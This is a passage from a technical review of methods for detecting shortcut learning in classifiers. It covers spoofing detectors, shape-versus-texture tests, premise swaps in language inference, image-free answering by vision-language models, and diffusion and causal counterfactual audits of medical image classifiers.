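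Rubio and colleagues made no such edits to ASVspoof 5, the newest dataset, and only compared its recordings' measurable properties. Silence hardly distinguishes the classes in its test set, because the organisers trimmed the silences and evened out the volume, but they left the differences in the training set. A noise-only detector trained on both the 2019 and the ASVspoof 5 data still had a *δ* of +15.6 when the researchers added silence to the 2019 fakes, so the extra data did not remove the shortcut.

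Detectors could also use cues other than silence. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) planted five cues in the 2019 data by editing only one class in training, then edited either the same class or the other one in the test. A classical statistical detector had an EER of 7.9% on the original data. With MP3 compression as the cue, its EER was 0.0% when the same class was compressed in the test and at least 97.9% when the other class was. When the edit replaced non-speech sections with pure digital silence, the EER was 0.6–2.4% for the same class and 82–91% for the other. Unfamiliar inputs alone would tend to push the EER towards 50%, so values this far above 50% show that the detector was relying on the cue.

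Shim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the detectors' scores. In this regression, *d* is the gap between the average scores of genuine and fake speech without the cue, and *β* is the influence of the cue. The average gap is *d* + 2*β* when the cue agrees with training and *d* − 2*β* when it is reversed. For digital silence in the classical detector, *d* was 0.243 and *β* was 0.341, so reversing the cue changed the average gap from 0.93 to −0.44. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (2026) extends the method to speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person.

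### Shape against texture

A dispute about image classifiers shows how much a test's result can depend on the choice of edit. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which suggested that they relied on texture. But they had not been trained on line drawings, so unfamiliarity could also explain the result.

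The researchers therefore made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images that looked more like photographs, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. Networks and people sorted the images into 16 categories. The shape bias is *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ is the number that match the texture. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

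The preference for texture came from the training data as well as the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the cue-conflict test. The "texture" taken from a photograph also carries colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

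*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. Masking the texture outside the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did, without any change to the networks.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a proportion of accuracy on the original images.

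| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

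The edits differed in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This biases the comparison towards finding that shape matters more. Shuffling also creates straight edges between pieces that don't match, and the researchers acknowledge that these edges may affect a network by themselves. A control test could check for this by drawing the same grid on the image without moving the pieces.

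### How the test changed the answer

A cue-conflict test and a suppression test can support different conclusions about the same network, even if both work perfectly, because the first measures which cue is stronger and the second measures whether the network can classify an image without one of them. Suppose texture gives a class 3 points of evidence, shape gives it 2, and the network outputs the class with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, the network always outputs "elephant", so its texture preference is 100%. For an ordinary cat with the texture removed, it still outputs "cat", because no other class has any points.

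Removing a shortcut feature may reduce a network's performance only slightly while the core feature is still present, even if the network would follow the shortcut whenever the two disagreed. A test that only removes the shortcut feature could therefore miss this reliance, but a test that reverses the feature would reveal it.

The dispute is also partly about what "texture" means. If the texture in cue-conflict images includes pieces of outline, a network that uses local shape will appear to rely on texture. Both studies found that convolutional networks with basic training rely much more on small-scale structure than people do.

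Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both tests in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When people named the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The shape bias also does not show how well a network uses either cue, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert's approach does not fully account for fine texture.

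Their alternative presents shape and texture in separate images, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. An image scores 1/*r* if the network ranks the right class *r*th among all its classes. The average score for each cue measures how well the network uses that cue, and the ratio of the averages measures the network's preference. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one.

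The new figure fits Burgert and colleagues' claim that there is no strong texture bias. But Kim and colleagues chose their classes and images so that both cues would be about equally easy to recognise, and this choice partly determines what counts as an even balance. In any test, a network's measured preference for texture depends on the images used.

### Replacing one part of a two-part input

Many language tasks have inputs in two parts. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained only on the hypotheses got 61.7% right on MNLI, a standard dataset, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%.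 This is possible without the premise because the wording of a hypothesis can hint at the label. For instance, people who write contradictory hypotheses tend to use words like "no".

This shows that the hypotheses contain a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both parts uses it. Deleting the premise from such a model's input would not settle the matter either, since the model has never seen a hypothesis alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore replace the premise with one from a random other example. Both parts are then ordinary sentences, but they have nothing to do with each other, so the right answer is almost always "neutral". Taking only the examples that the model had not already called neutral, they define

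attentiveness = proportion of answers that change after the swap.

The researchers checked 50 swapped examples by hand for each of ten datasets and found that the answer should change in 92–100% of cases. They dropped an eleventh dataset, SNLI, because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its swapped examples. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, many of which describe a man or a woman, so two unrelated captions can appear to contradict each other.

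On RTE, another inference dataset, models changed at least 97% of their answers after a swap. On MNLI they changed only 47–82%, so they often ignored the premise. But models did not always rely on a shortcut that was present in the data. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models trained on part of the input beat always guessing the most common answer by 32–71 points, yet models trained on the full input changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap.

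GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples in its prompt to 62.0% with three sets of examples, while its ordinary accuracy improved. An accuracy test alone would not have revealed the drop in attentiveness.

The test also covered questions about images. BLIP, an image-and-text model, changed 89.6% of its answers when the researchers swapped the question but only 65.1% when they swapped the image. The paper describes this as greater attention to images, but by its own definition the figures indicate greater attention to questions. In 4 of 25 hand-checked cases, the old answer was still right for the new image, which explains part of the gap.

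A model can pass the swap test and still use a shortcut. If it predicts "implies" whenever the two sentences share many words, it will change its answer after a swap, because the random replacement shares few words with the remaining sentence. As a remedy, Elazar and colleagues tried training on swapped examples. This raised one model's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its accuracy, but the model may only have learned to recognise unrelated pairs.

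*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) shows that edited examples can be easy to recognize as edited. In some benchmarks, researchers created unanswerable questions by masking part of an image or by pairing a question with a random image from another source. A simple classifier given only the image identified them with an AUC of 1.00 for the masked images and 0.84 for the randomly paired ones.

### Answering questions about a missing image

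Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can answer many questions about images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, and in medical cases they tended to describe a disease.

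In an extreme case, researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters that could not process images on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it did better than all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

Unfamiliarity is less of a concern here, because it would normally lower accuracy, and accuracy stayed high. However, the 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions in a microscopy benchmark correctly without images and 62% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. After subtracting 20 points from both scores, the share it kept is about 57%. Other counts in the same study imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% of its accuracy on this benchmark, even without correcting for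 guessing.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model uses subtler patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present. If so, the common test of asking models to guess will miss some questions that don't need an image.

The researchers also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On those from the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the filter itself distorts the score. Three models choosing at random among five options would together remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The remaining questions may also have wording that points to a wrong answer.

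How well a model can answer questions without the image depends heavily on the benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) found that models given only text could answer 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, because the wording gave away the answer or the question required only general knowledge. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open-weight models answered 40–69% of one set of questions with the image and only 5–9% without it.

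A model's score can stay the same without the image because the model uses a shortcut, or because it already fails the task with the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points on some tasks and barely changed them on others. On one task in the second group, all three models scored zero with or without the image, so their scores could not fall. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma 4 31B got every answer right without seeing an image, which points to a shortcut.

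Removing only part of the image can also mislead. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens (the pieces into which a model divides a picture) lowered accuracy by only about 3% on a test of whether a named object is present. The paper takes this as a sign that the test hardly requires vision. But the remaining quarter of the tokens were scattered over the whole picture, and may be enough to recognise most large objects.

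## Tests with generated counterfactuals

Researchers can use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images or recordings, to make edited inputs more like the tested model's training data. They use generative models for counterfactual explanations, which can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, and shortcut counterfactuals, which test one named feature.

A counterfactual explanation uses the model under test to guide the edit, while a shortcut counterfactual uses something else, such as a separate network that detects pacemakers. In the second case, the model under test only scores the original and edited images.

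### Searching for a different decision

The edited input *x*′ must give the desired output *y*′ while staying close to the original input *x*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* combined these two aims in a single quantity to minimise:

*λ* · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The number *λ* sets the weight of the output error relative to the distance *d*. Suppose the model's output equals its input, with *x* = 0.2 and *y*′ = 1, and *d* is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′. The best *x*′ is 0.6 for *λ* = 1 and 0.92 for *λ* = 9. In practice, one raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′.

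This formula does not require *x*′ to be realistic, so for an X-ray with 50,000 pixels, the search tends to find an adversarial example unless a generative model produces *x*′.

### How a diffusion model makes the edit

Many recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. During training, a computer mixes each image *x*₀ with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*.

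The number *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level *t* rises. A network learns to estimate the noise *ε* from the noisy image *x*ₜ. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, describe how Jeanneret and colleagues adapted this process to make counterfactuals. Their method, DiME, has four steps:

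1. Add noise to the original image, but stop partway so that its general layout survives.
2. Estimate what the image would look like without the noise. Calculate how to change it so that a classifier moves towards the desired class while the image stays close to the original.
3. Remove a little noise, and shift the result in the direction found in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains.

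In step 3, the diffusion model would normally draw the next image from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *Σ*. Guidance shifts the mean to *μ* − *Σ*∇, where ∇ is the gradient of the combined loss from step 2. The shift is larger in the early, noisy steps because *Σ* is larger there. Denoising keeps the image realistic while the gradient moves it towards the desired class.

Step 2 is the slow part. The classifier learned from clean images and gives poor guidance on noisy ones, so DiME runs a complete denoising process at every step just to get a clean image. The cost therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. Weng and colleagues replaced the inner process with a single calculation, which rearranges the equation above:

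estimated *x*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · estimated *ε*) / √*a*ₜ.

For example, suppose *a*ₜ is 0.64, a pixel's true value is 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy pixel is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8, or about 0.58. Such estimates are blurry at first but improve as the noise decreases. The new method, FastDiME, edited 1,000 photographs of faces in 46 minutes, while DiME took more than 12 hours.

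A diffusion model does not completely prevent adversarial examples. If the guiding classifier is easy to fool, a small and meaningless change can flip its output, and the guidance then stops before the image has visibly changed. Weng and colleagues found that this caused most of their failures. Researchers can switch to a more robust guiding classifier when making shortcut counterfactuals, but not when explaining a particular model, because that model has to supply the guidance.

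### From single images to frequency tables

A counterfactual explains a single decision, so an auditor might have to inspect hundreds to notice a pattern. Hinns and Martens (2024) automated this process in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. A segmentation model first divides each image into regions and gives them labels such as "rock" or "tree". The program then edits one region at a time, by blurring it, changing its colour or filling it with generated content, and records whether the classifier's decision changes. A label's counterfactual frequency is the number of regions with that label whose edit changed the decision.

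Hinns and Martens tried this on a dataset in which the training pictures of each activity share a setting. For example, all the climbers are on natural rock. A network trained on these pictures classified 99.4% of them correctly, but only 21.4% of the test pictures, which show other settings, such as indoor climbing walls. In the training pictures of climbing, rock accounted for 46.2% of the decision changes and trees for 11.7%. They conclude that the table reveals the shortcut without any shifted test data.

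The table points to rock, but the percentages partly reflect how common each region is. If rock appeared in every picture and trees in a quarter of them, they would produce about the same four-to-one ratio even if they were equally important. Rock may also cover more of the picture, so blurring it would remove more information.

Counting changed decisions across all pictures can easily miss a rare shortcut. Hinns and Martens planted one by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, or about 5% of all the pictures. Removing the watermark changed the decision in only 1.2% of all pictures, so watermarks ranked seventh among the labels, behind trees, grass and sky. But when a watermark was present, removing it changed the decision 24.5% of the time, the highest rate for any label.

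Even the second table is inconclusive. Banners came close behind at 23.8% and rock at 21.7%, and the comparison mixes two kinds of edit, because the researchers filled in the watermarks with generated content but blurred everything else. The general segmentation model also had no label for watermarks, so the researchers prompted a second model with the word "watermark". The method can therefore find unsuspected shortcuts only among the things its segmentation model has labels for.

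Generated edits can introduce unintended changes. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, a standard ImageNet classifier changed its decision in 68.8% of cases for rivers and 71.5% for seas. But the generator sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boat or wrote text on the grass. Replacing the water with newly generated water would have been a useful sham control.

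Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, do not need a list of nameable objects. They point out that following a classifier's gradient can change several correlated things at once. In a counterfactual for a hair-colour classifier, for example, the person's hair, makeup and gender may all change together. Their method instead uses a "dictionary" of directions in the internal space of a pretrained network, where each direction corresponds roughly to one visual concept. If *z* is the network's representation of an image and *v* is one of the directions, the edit is

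*z*′ = *z* + *δv*,

where *δ* sets the size of the change. A diffusion model then turns *z*′ back into an image. An edit counts only if the classifier under test changes its decision and the intended concept has measurably changed.

They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways, using a dictionary of 6,144 directions. One of the highest-ranked directions was automatically labelled "tracks", and 40 verified edits along it changed the classifier's decision. Comparing images from before and after the edits showed that the direction represented a view down the middle of a track receding into the distance, rather than rails in general. Nobody had reported this shortcut before. The ranking cannot determine whether a feature is a shortcut, however. A person had to look at the images to see that two other directions, whose labels were unhelpful,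 changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence.

### An emotion classifier that used the edges of its input

Edited recordings are harder to check than edited photographs because few people can tell whether a waveform is realistic. In *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict emotion from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The data came from 23 people who wore a headset with 14 electrodes while watching 18 film clips. One network predicted whether a person had rated a clip as pleasant, and another predicted whether they had found it arousing. The researchers filtered the signals into three frequency bands and gave the networks the resulting waveforms rather than summaries of them.

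Each network divided a minute of EEG into ten six-second windows, classified each window and averaged the results. On people left out of training, balanced accuracy was only 55% for pleasantness and 52% for arousal. It reached about 65% when the researchers set each person's decision threshold using that person's own ratings. The counterfactuals therefore explain networks that had learned little about emotion.

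To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed the network's internal representation of a recording until the predicted class flipped to the target class, then used a decoder to turn it back into EEG. Their objective rewarded reaching the target class, staying close to the original, keeping signal strength and relationships between electrodes realistic, and being near the centre of the target class. They then ran the decoded EEG through the classifier, because decoding might not preserve the flip. Every search flipped the class predicted from the internal representation, but the classifier assigned the target class to only 89% of the decoded recordings for pleasantness and 67% for arousal.

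Encoding and decoding the recordings without any edit also changed the predicted class for 38% of the pleasantness recordings and 24% of the arousal recordings. The researchers therefore examined flips only in recordings whose predicted class had stayed the same after this step. They also ran a control that made the decoded signal more realistic without aiming for a different class.

This control kept one change from being mistaken for a sign of low arousal. In a counterfactual for low arousal, the strength of one frequency band rose by 91% at an electrode near the back of the head. The control produced almost exactly the same increase, so the rise came from correcting the decoder's errors, not from the emotion.

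The researchers subtracted the control from the counterfactual to isolate the part of the edit that came from targeting a different class. In a typical recording, almost 60% of that part's energy was in the first and last quarter-second of each window, which together make up 8% of the window. All 202 of the flips they tested remained when they kept the edit only at these edges, compared with 39 when they kept it only in the middle 92%.

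The network's design probably explains this. It processes each window once forwards and once backwards and classifies it from the final state of each pass, so the samples at the two ends are the last ones it processes. A test on real EEG from four people per task supported this explanation. The researchers replaced the middle five seconds of each window with EEG from another recording of the same person, and the predicted probability typically changed by 0.0003 or less. Replacing the whole window changed it by 0.15–0.18. Because this test does not involve the decoder, it is the best evidence that the networks ignored most of their input.

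The window edges may not strictly be a shortcut, since nothing suggests they predict emotion better than the rest of the recording does. But nobody had set out to test them, and a table of average band strengths would not have revealed the problem.

### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Many patients with heart disease have a pacemaker, which is easy to see on a chest X-ray. A network trained to detect an enlarged heart might therefore rely on the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tested for this by using FastDiME to remove the pacemaker from each X-ray, or to add one, and comparing the network's output before and after. Comparing its accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers would not isolate the pacemaker's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways.

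The procedure is the guided diffusion described above, except that the guidance comes from a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers. The researchers also wanted to leave the rest of the patient unchanged, so they added a mask. Halfway through the denoising, the program begins comparing the estimated clean image with the original. It marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold and slightly enlarges the marked area. If *M* is 1 inside this area and 0 outside it, the program replaces the current image with

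*M* · (edited image) + (1 − *M*) · (original image with the same amount of noise).

Weng and colleagues' method recalculates the mask at each later step, so nobody has to outline the pacemaker by hand. An earlier method restricted the changes only after the edit was finished, by filling in the remaining areas without guidance, which can undo the edit. When Weng and colleagues added this step to a version of their method without the mask, the proportion of successful changes to people's smiles fell from 99.8% to 64.0%. With the mask, it stayed at about 99%.

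To check that the test measures reliance on a shortcut, they trained networks on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. In the 50% set, the shortcut was unrelated to the label. They did this with pacemakers as the shortcut for enlarged hearts, and with chest drains as the shortcut for pneumothorax. The last two columns of the table give the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

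| Shortcut | Positive cases with shortcut | AUC, same bias as training | AUC, balanced test | Change when removed | Change when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
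| Chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The more strongly the shortcut predicted the label in training, the more the output changed. The same was true for rulers in photographs of skin lesions and for smiles as a cue to a person's age. All three networks for a given shortcut received the same edited images, so the 50% network acts as a control. Its output barely changed on average, so the edits alone did not make an X-ray look healthier or sicker.

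The researchers' main measure is less clear than these averages. It ignores the direction of each change:

mean absolute difference = average of |*f*(original) − *f*(edited)|.

For pacemakers, it was 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 in the three networks. The 0.12 came from the control network, for which the pacemaker was not a useful shortcut, and the 75% network's 0.15 was only slightly higher. Without the control, an auditor could easily have mistaken 0.12 for evidence of a shortcut.

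The results for chest drains show a more serious problem. The network trained on the 100% set clearly relied on the drain, since its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data, but removing the drain lowered its output by only 0.04. This is probably because FastDiME often failed to remove the drain completely. In a separate test of the edits, removal changed the drain classifier's confidence by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. When an edit hardly changes a model's output, the auditor still has to check that the feature is gone.

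### Counterfactuals from a causal model

FastDiME edits an image until a classifier no longer detects the feature. Another approach is to model how the image came about, using the theory of counterfactuals developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model describes an image as

*x* = *f*(*v*, *u*),

where *v* contains known causes, such as the patient's age or the position of the X-ray machine, and *u* contains everything else that makes this image unique. To find a counterfactual, one takes three steps:

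1. Abduction: use the image and its known causes to infer *u*.
2. Action: change one of the known causes.
3. Prediction: calculate the new image from the changed cause and the same *u*.

Suppose the function *f* computes an image's brightness as twice the exposure time plus a contribution *u* from the patient's body. If the brightness is 11 and the exposure time is 4, *u* must be 3. If the exposure time had been 2, the same patient's image would have had a brightness of 2 · 2 + 3 = 7. For real images, a neural network has to learn *f*, and *u* is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

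Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, applied a causal generative model to brain scans to test whether a trained classifier used a person's sex or the site of the scan. The scans came from 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people at nine sites. They removed sex or site information from the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer, which feed into its final decision, rather than from the scans.

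Removing the site lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used the site, but not sex, as a shortcut. Their test measures the effect on the diagnosis, not just whether a layer contains information about the site.

The result for sex also suggests that the procedure does not damage the classifier in general. But removing information about the site could remove some real signs of disease, for example if one site saw patients at a later stage than another, so the drop of 0.09 may overstate the size of the shortcut. The remaining AUC of 0.65 could still depend partly on other shortcuts.

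*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a model that edits the image itself. RadCF takes four known causes into account: the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, and whether there is fluid around the lungs (an effusion). It compresses the X-ray, then moves the compressed version in 200 small steps to a point that looks like random noise, which serves as *u*. To make the counterfactual, RadCF changes one cause and runs the steps in reverse.

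The researchers used RadCF to test whether effusion detectors rely on the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually enters from the back in patients who can stand, and often from the front in those too ill to stand. They built ten training sets from NIH X-rays with an increasingly strong link between beam direction and effusion. In the most biased set, 81% of the back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. They trained detectors on each set and used RadCF to switch the beam direction in the test images.

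Switching the direction changed 11% of the predictions for the least biased detectors and 47% for the most biased ones. As a control, the researchers flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their colours. These changes had about the same effect at every level of bias, so the biased detectors were not simply more sensitive to any change in the image. Even in the least biased set, effusion rates were 18% for back-to-front images and 10% for the others, so part of the 11% may also reflect a weak shortcut.

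The AUC on real images fell as the bias increased, but it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem. A detector that used only the beam direction would have an AUC of about 0.96 on data with the strongest bias, so the test images were probably less biased than the training images. If so, the falling AUC was itself a warning sign. An auditor who had only test data with the full bias would not have seen the fall, and counterfactuals are most useful in that situation.

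The team also added counterfactual images with the beam direction switched to the training data. The table compares detectors trained with and without these images at three levels of bias, where bias is the probability that an effusion case was imaged with the beam passing from back to front.

| Level of bias | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, with counterfactuals | AUC on real images, ordinary | AUC on real images, with counterfactuals |
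|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| 0.75 | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| 0.95 | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.703 | 0.712 |

The added images greatly reduced reliance on beam direction, but they barely improved detection of effusions in real X-rays. The estimates are also rough. Ordinary training at the strongest bias gave 59.3% here but 47% in the first experiment, and the result varied by about 20 percentage points between repeated runs.

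A detector trained on generated images might learn to recognise and ignore the generator's edits while still relying just as much on the real difference between the two directions. To guard against this, Xing and colleagues made the training images with one version of RadCF and tested the detectors with another. This is sensible, although two versions of the same model may make similar mistakes.

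### When the generator has learned the same shortcut

The main objection to all these tests is that the generator can learn correlations from its training data too. If most people with pacemakers in that data have enlarged hearts, the generator may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker from an image. A detector that correctly measures heart size would then change its output, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the detector had relied on the pacemaker.

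Weng and colleagues acknowledged this risk and took two steps to reduce it. They trained the classifiers that guide the medical edits only on patients with the disease, so the classifiers could not use signs of the disease to recognise the shortcut. The mask also prevents changes far from the edited area. Neither step rules out the problem, because the diffusion model itself may have learned the association, and a pacemaker can lie close to the heart. Some of their edited faces changed in more than the smile.

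There is no photograph of the same patient without the pacemaker to compare with the edited image. Monteiro and colleagues therefore proposed three indirect checks, which Xing and colleagues applied to RadCF:

- Composition: if nothing changes in the known causes, the model should return the original image.
- Reversibility: if one changes a cause and then changes it back, the original image should return.
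- Effectiveness: a separate classifier should recognise the new value of the changed cause and find the other causes unchanged.

Measuring composition can reveal that a generator does not suit the data. Xing and colleagues pretrained a generator on X-rays from Stanford and adapted it to X-rays from the NIH. The composition error, where 0 means identical, was 0.092 when they left the part that compresses and restores images unchanged, and 0.015 when they adapted that part too. An auditor using the first version would have tested the detector on images with visibly distorted lungs.

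Composition and reversibility mean little without effectiveness, because a generator that always returned the original image would score perfectly on both. One of the older models in the comparison came close to doing this. When asked to change a patient's age, it had a reversibility error of 0.000, but the apparent age in its edited images missed the target by an average of 22.5 years, the worst result of the four models.

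Effectiveness in turn depends on the classifier that judges the images. Xing and colleagues had six independent classifiers judge whether RadCF had added or removed an effusion, and the success rate for the same images ranged from 32% to 47%. The classifiers mostly agreed on which generators were better, so the check is more reliable for comparing generators than for certifying one.

The classifier used to check the counterfactuals can also have the same bias as the generator. If an effusion classifier relies on beam direction, its output cannot show whether switching the direction altered the effusion, so the researchers trained separate classifiers for the two directions. They classified the effusion as unchanged in 73% of images after the basic RadCF model switched the beam direction, compared with 83% after it changed the patient's age. Some of the apparent changes are probably classifier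 errors, but the difference suggests that switching the direction sometimes altered the signs of disease too.

Such unintended changes could explain part of the 11% of predictions that changed for the least biased detectors. They are less likely to explain the rise to 47%, because the same generator made the edits for every detector, so comparing several models on the same edited images is more informative than testing one. An auditor of a published model can rarely do this, because it requires training other models with known amounts of bias.

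The causal method also assumes that *u* is independent of the known causes, but in practice *u* retains some information about the original beam direction. Xing and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the direction from *u* alone, and for one version of RadCF it had an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance. The counterfactual may therefore retain features of the old direction. If a hidden factor affects both the image and one of the known causes, the model may also attribute that factor's effects to the wrong cause, and the data alone cannot show whether this has happened.

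The three checks cover only measured features. RadCF's tests on NIH images tracked age, sex, beam direction and effusion, so they would not have detected a chest drain if the generator had also added one.

A sham control can at least show how much the generator itself affects the tested model's predictions. The simplest sham control is to run an image through the generator without changing any cause, then give the output to the model. The composition check uses the same output but measures the change in appearance instead of the change in prediction. Inserra and colleagues' unedited EEG recordings served as a sham control. The flips and colour changes in the RadCF audit did not, because those images never passed through the generator.

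The published validations are also easier than a real audit in one respect. Researchers trained the RadCF generator on 100,000 NIH X-rays, but trained the biased detectors on sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 in which they had created the association. The generator's training data therefore included many exceptions to that association. An auditor who has only the biased data must train the generator on it too, and if every patient with a pacemaker in those data has an enlarged heart, the generator has no examples of a pacemaker next to a healthy heart to learn from.

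## How well the detection methods find known shortcuts

When an audit of a published model finds no shortcut, the auditor usually can't tell whether the model has none or the method missed it. Researchers therefore test detection methods on networks whose shortcuts they already know, in most cases because they planted them. A good method detects the shortcut in networks that use it and doesn't flag networks that ignore it.

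### Attribution maps for networks that do and don't use a tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attribution maps for both kinds of error. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, read knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

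To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the artefact's class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as healthy if, for every artefact, fewer than 10% moved. This is a shortcut counterfactual test, so the study in effect judged the maps against counterfactual probing.

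The researchers then used four methods to make maps for images that all contained the tag, and compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The table gives the range of similarity scores across the methods. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
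| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

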